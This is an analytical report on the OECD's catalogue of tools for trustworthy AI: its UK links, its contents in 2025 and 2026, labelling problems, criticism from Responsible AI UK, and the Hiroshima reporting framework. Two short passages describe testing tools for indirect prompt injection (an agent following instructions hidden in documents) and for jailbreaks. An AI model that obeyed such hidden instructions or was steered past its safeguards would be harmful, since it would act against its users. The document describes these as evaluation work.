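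The catalogue had good reason to leave out drafts, because their wording can change and a company that built its processes around one might have to start again. But the rule also excluded the standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were then writing, at the European Commission's request, to support the EU AI Act. Khullar expected these standards to be the main way for organisations to comply, so a company preparing for the Act would have missed the drafts most relevant to its plans if it searched only the catalogue.

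A firm that sells software for screening job applicants in the EU, for example, could find and use published standards on AI terms or measuring bias from the catalogue. To see what the supporting European standards might require, it had to consult the Hub or the standards bodies. It also had to look elsewhere for a general cybersecurity standard, even though an attacker who gets into the applicant database can do harm without touching the AI model. The catalogue was a reasonable place to start, but a firm that treated it as a complete checklist could have overlooked the European standards and general cybersecurity.

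### The two links by December 2026

The Portfolio is still online but shows little sign of growth. In August 2026, DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* (2025) still credited the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which no longer existed, and listed no update after 30 January 2025. Officials may have added case studies without recording the change on the page. In 2023, Scott had announced that the next round would come in September, three months after the launch.

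By September 2025, the government's focus had moved from examples of assurance to the people who provide it. DSIT's roadmap, published that month, mentions neither the Portfolio nor the OECD catalogue. DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certifying or registering professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with professionals. DSIT called standards the "bedrock" of quality assurance, but said that those for AI were still developing and that certifying a process too early might suggest a consensus that did not exist. The plan did not cover certifying AI products.

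DSIT cited the World Privacy Forum's finding as evidence that some tools don't work, writing that as much as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. This overstates the finding, which came from a small sample and counted mere mentions of such metrics. The concern is reasonable, but a collection of unendorsed case studies does little to address it.

DSIT also promised an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to develop the profession. The consortium launched in June 2026 in partnership with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). By September its members were working on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurance providers need from developers, according to techUK's *One year on*. The National Physical Laboratory,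 one of the Hub's partners, was leading a new Centre for AI Measurement.

After DSIT was abolished, it was unclear which part of government would be responsible for this work. Penketh wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was still waiting to hear where in government the consortium would be placed. The Institute of Directors warned in *After DSIT* that responsibility for technology policy could become fragmented. Britain remained involved with the catalogue through the AI Security Institute, which had a part in the OECD's 2026 call for tools.

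The state of the standards link is harder to establish. Khullar promised continuous updates as new standards came out, but neither the Hub nor the OECD appears to have confirmed since then that they are continuing. Updates matter most for standards that were drafts in 2024, because the catalogue includes only published standards. Until one of the partners clarifies this, anyone who relies on the catalogue for standards should compare it with the Hub's own database.

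## Who uses the catalogue and what it contains, 2025 to 2026

The best figures for the catalogue's size come from the summer of 2025. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) reports 938 tools on 17 July. Of these, 24 were trust marks, which are labels or certificates for AI systems or organisations that meet a scheme's criteria. Two weeks later the total was 939, according to *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from the British research programme Responsible AI UK (RAi UK).

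RAi UK also gives an earlier figure of "over 1000" and notes that the OECD had withdrawn a number of frameworks at its latest twice-yearly review. So the OECD seems to remove old entries, as promised in its rules. No later total appears to be public. The OECD added at least 40 entries between June and mid-November 2026, but we don't know how many it removed, so we can't tell whether the catalogue has grown.

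### What the OECD added in 2026

In mid-November 2026, 13 of the 20 newest entries in the OECD catalogue were technical tools and seven were procedural. Only one, the TrustedMCP directory, was also an educational tool. At least seven dealt with AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out tasks with little supervision.

An agent that reads documents may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. The Indirect Prompt Injection Lab measures this with a mock support agent. It tests five attacks on three models, with no defence and with each of four defences, for a total of 75 combinations. A script then uses the agent's records to separate mere attempts from attacks that did harm.

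Other new entries are for organisations that already run agents. OpenGuardrails lets a company connect its agents once to a shared system that checks each request and response and returns a verdict. An agent register from the AI Assurance Institute in Ireland records how much autonomy each agent has, which tools it may use and which combinations of tools are risky. One risky combination would be access to both incoming email and payments.

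Visitors have to judge the value of each tool themselves. On 12 October the OECD added the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, from a consortium of companies and universities. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The benchmark applies known jailbreaks to prompts in eleven hazard categories and compares the results with a baseline. For instance, if a model gave unsafe answers to 2% of the plain prompts and 14% of the jailbreak prompts, the jailbreaks would have raised its rate of unsafe answers by 12 percentage points.

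Three weeks later the OECD added the AI Bias Auditing Tool, the script discussed earlier that computes one fairness metric from a table and is designed for beginners. The script and the benchmark are both labelled "technical", so a search for technical tools returns both, and neither has a grade. A careful reader can tell them apart by their descriptions, since one names the consortium and the other mentions beginners. The script may well be more useful to a student than the benchmark, but it would be a problem if a company ran it once and told customers that it had audited its system for bias.

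The number of entries in the catalogue is only a rough count of tools, because some entries are hard to recognise as tools for trustworthy AI and at least one platform is listed twice. In early June the OECD added FlowMS, which looks for unusual water use in Amazon's buildings, and Amazon Nova Premier, an AI model. FlowMS is the kind of single application that the OECD's working group set aside in 2020. The entry for Nova Premier describes how Amazon tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Other developers could learn from those tests, but the model itself doesn't make anyone else's system more trustworthy. In August the OECD listed GovAI, the Australian government's AI platform, once as a technical tool and once as an educational one.

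### Which principles the tools serve

Papademas and colleagues analysed the full catalogue. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Relatively few tools addressed explainability or digital security, and very few addressed environmental sustainability.

Transparency and explainability are easy to confuse. A lender that published a full account of the data behind its credit-scoring system would be transparent, but it might still be unable to tell applicants why the system rejected them. Papademas and colleagues suspect that companies prefer transparency because it is easier to achieve.

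| Type of tool | Most common objectives | Objectives with few tools |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Transparency, robustness, fairness | Explainability, security |
| Procedural | Transparency, fairness, privacy | Explainability, security, data governance, sustainability |
| Educational | Transparency, privacy, fairness, human agency and control | Explainability, security, data governance, sustainability |

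Educational tools were the rarest type. Papademas and colleagues take this as a sign that organisations rely on software and checklists and neglect training. They may be right, but the way the OECD collects tools probably also contributes to the low number. Its automated system retrieves code from GitHub, while somebody has to fill in a form to add a training course.

The same system could affect the ranking of objectives. According to the OECD, the system selects the most popular projects for each AI principle. If GitHub had 5,000 projects on fairness and 500 on energy use, and the system selected the top tenth of each, the catalogue would list 500 and 50, the same proportions as on GitHub. The smaller number for energy use would reflect a gap in open-source software, but companies may be doing work on energy use that never appears on GitHub.

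The analysis of lifecycle stages and audiences covers only the 24 trust marks. Papademas and colleagues extend the lifecycle finding to "most tools and certifications" in their abstract, but their data do not support this. Because there are so few marks, each one also changes any percentage by about four points.

The marks most often covered testing and operation, and much less often planning, design or data collection, as might be expected when a certifier needs something to certify. Leaving out the early stages could be expensive, because a lender that discovers biased loan records only when it applies for a mark may have to rebuild a finished model. Papademas and colleagues would like marks to include requirements for the design stage, such as an ethical impact assessment before development.

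The trust marks most often targeted data scientists, developers and business leaders, and many also targeted all employees of a company. Few targeted policymakers or the public sector. The skills the marks required included programming and data management. Papademas and colleagues conclude that trust marks are largely a form of self-policing by industry. The data on target users only weakly support this conclusion, because a regulator or customer can rely on a certificate without applying the scheme behind it. Data on who checks the company would be better evidence.

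### How far to trust the labels

Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that they adopted the OECD's labels without recoding the entries. ChatGPT assigned some of those labels. The OECD reviews them but gives no error rate. The study therefore measures how the OECD's database describes the tools, which may differ from what the tools do.

Labelling errors would matter most where two labels have similar meanings. In a hypothetical example, 300 tools are about transparency and 60 are about explainability, a ratio of 5 to 1. If ChatGPT labels a third of the explainability tools as transparency tools, the counts become 320 and 40, and the ratio rises to 8 to 1. The ranking is still right, but the gap looks much larger than it is. The finding that there are few sustainability tools is probably more reliable, because a model is less likely to confuse energy use with fairness.

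Missing labels are another problem. Only five of the 20 newest entries in November 2026 showed a lifecycle stage in the listing, so a count by stage based on the listing would leave out the other 15. To check how reliable the rankings are, two people could relabel a random hundred entries and compare their labels with the OECD's. This would take a few days.

The mix has probably also changed since July 2025. Six of the 20 newest entries concern the security of AI systems, including the jailbreak benchmark and Nvidia's software for proving that nobody has tampered with a chip. Security tools may be less scarce than they were, but one month of additions can't make up the shortage in a catalogue of more than 900 tools. None of the 20 is mainly about explainability or sustainability.

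### Who uses it

Vendors are the easiest users to find. Holistic AI announced five of its products as "approved" tools, including a bias audit for companies that must comply with New York City's law on automated hiring tools. A client looking for an auditor could easily mistake the listing for accreditation. In a March 2024 press release, Holistic AI (2024) used the more accurate word "included", but described the catalogue as a source of "robust solutions". Such announcements show that a listing has marketing value, but not that anyone found the product through the catalogue.

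Governments and public programmes mostly refer other people to the catalogue. The British government links to it from its own page of case studies. AI Singapore, a national AI programme, recommends it on its learning site and says that such a catalogue offers "a framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of different AI systems". The catalogue does not grade its entries, however, so it cannot provide such a framework.

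Researchers use the catalogue as data. Papademas and colleagues used it for their count, and Kaye and Dixon searched it in 2023 for contested fairness and explainability measures. Both studies examined the catalogue itself and did not use it to make an AI system more trustworthy.

The OECD built the catalogue for engineers and auditors, but there is very little evidence about their use of it. The OECD does not appear to have published visitor numbers, and nobody seems to have surveyed practitioners about the catalogue.

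### The objection from Responsible AI UK

RAi UK points out that the OECD published its list without assessing whether the tools are relevant or effective. It adds that there is "little evidence that any of these are widely used" and limited evidence that they benefit businesses.

The white paper followed an online workshop in April 2025 with people from government, industry and research projects. Participants gave several reasons why toolkits go unused. Companies tend to keep their existing procedures unless a law or a threat to their reputation forces a change, and they fear that a toolkit will soon be out of date. Small firms lack the time and money, and can't easily estimate what they would gain. Many developers build toolkits without much input from their intended users.

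A larger catalogue could worsen the "decision paralysis" that RAi UK warns of, when users face many tools with similar aims and can't tell which one suits them. RAi UK also notes the lack of standardised metrics for evaluating what the OECD's tools do. These reasons come from discussion groups, so they are plausible explanations, not measurements of how common each problem is.

The objection is too strong if it covers every tool in the catalogue. The OECD automatically retrieves GitHub projects only if they are already popular, and data scientists do use SHAP. But these tools were popular before the OECD listed them, so their popularity is not evidence that the catalogue helped. The objection is much more convincing for guidelines, checklists and little-known software, and on the question of benefits.

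In one project described in the white paper, researchers gave delivery managers at the software company Kainos a set of cards with questions about 16 aspects of responsible innovation, and surveyed them every week for eight weeks. The managers found that the cards helped their teams reflect and plan what to do, although the extra time needed was an obstacle. Kainos thought the approach could lead to better results overall without necessarily speeding up the work. The project involved a single company working with the researchers who were promoting the cards, but it still gives potential users better evidence than most entries in the catalogue.

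The French programme Confiance.ai, which also took part in the workshop, has its own catalogue of tools for critical industries. The tools differ in maturity, but the programme has tested each on at least one use case. Although this is a minimal requirement, the OECD could not easily meet it for more than 900 tools. It could instead let visitors filter for tools that have a use case from someone other than the maker.

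The OECD does not seem to have replied to RAi UK directly. In 2026 it worked to add more tools to the catalogue and connect it to other projects.

### The open-source call and the Trusted AI Commons

On 17 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the OECD launched a call for open-source tools that assess, measure or monitor the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI. The OECD's partners in the call were the summit, Mozilla, ROOST, the French AI developer Mistral AI and the UK AI Security Institute. Submissions were due by 31 March. The partners promised to feature selected tools in the catalogue and to promote them.

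They argued that many existing tools are proprietary or need a lot of expertise, and drew a comparison with the early days of personal computing, when free antivirus software helped ordinary people feel safe. The comparison works for access to tools but less well for their use, because an antivirus program can recognise and remove a known virus, whereas the user of a bias test has to judge the results.

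*Turning AI ambition into action*, which the OECD wrote before the summit, said that the call would focus on underrepresented regions and languages. It is hard to tell whether this worked, because none of the entries from June to August 2026 is marked as coming from the call, and the OECD may have added the selected tools in April or May. Those entries include at least three open-source tools, among them GovLLM from France, which uses a panel of small models to judge each answer of a larger one. Colombia, India and Qatar each appear once among the 40 entries from June to November. No African country appears, although some entries give no country.

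The submissions were also meant to feed into the Trusted AI Commons, a planned repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks and methods for reducing bias. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes the Commons as open to everyone but designed especially for countries with few resources. India would host a small secretariat, a steering group would meet twice a year, and contributors would take part voluntarily. CPPR reports that UNICEF and 22 countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and the UK but not the United States, had endorsed the plan by February 2026.

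IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons" among the summit's results. The framework is a plan for a repository, and it is unclear whether the repository has since opened. If it opens, it will overlap with the catalogue and could have the same weakness. CPPR warns that a repository may achieve little if nobody has to audit the AI systems people use.

The catalogue gained political support in New Delhi. According to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), ministers and delegates of the Global Partnership on AI, now integrated with the OECD's work, included expanding the catalogue among their key projects.

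### Links from other OECD projects

The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is the clearest new route to the catalogue. The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and the OECD built the framework so that organisations could report publicly on how they follow the code. The OECD (2026) says that version 2.0, released on 28 May 2026, connects to the catalogue so that organisations can refer to tools they already use and contribute new ones. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce.

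This may explain the odd entries from June. The OECD added FlowMS, Amazon's model and a Salesforce benchmark for AI agents within a week of the launch. One of the framework's seven themes is "advancing human and global interests", and a company might well mention a project that saves water there, which would explain why a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI includes a water monitor. The entries don't mention the framework, so the connection is only a guess.

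Organisations had submitted 31 reports under the new version by the end of September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Counting the reports that name a tool from the catalogue would directly measure its use, at least among companies willing to report, but would not show whether the tools worked. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff would check whether reports were complete but not verify their substance. The OECD's website could therefore carry both an unverified tool and an unverified report that cites it.

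The OECD AI Policy Toolkit helps governments map their AI policies, set priorities and find examples from other countries. The OECD presented it alongside the Hiroshima framework at a ministerial meeting in June 2026. The OECD's website lists the toolkit and the catalogue separately in the same menu, but the OECD does not appear to have announced a link between them like the one in the Hiroshima framework.
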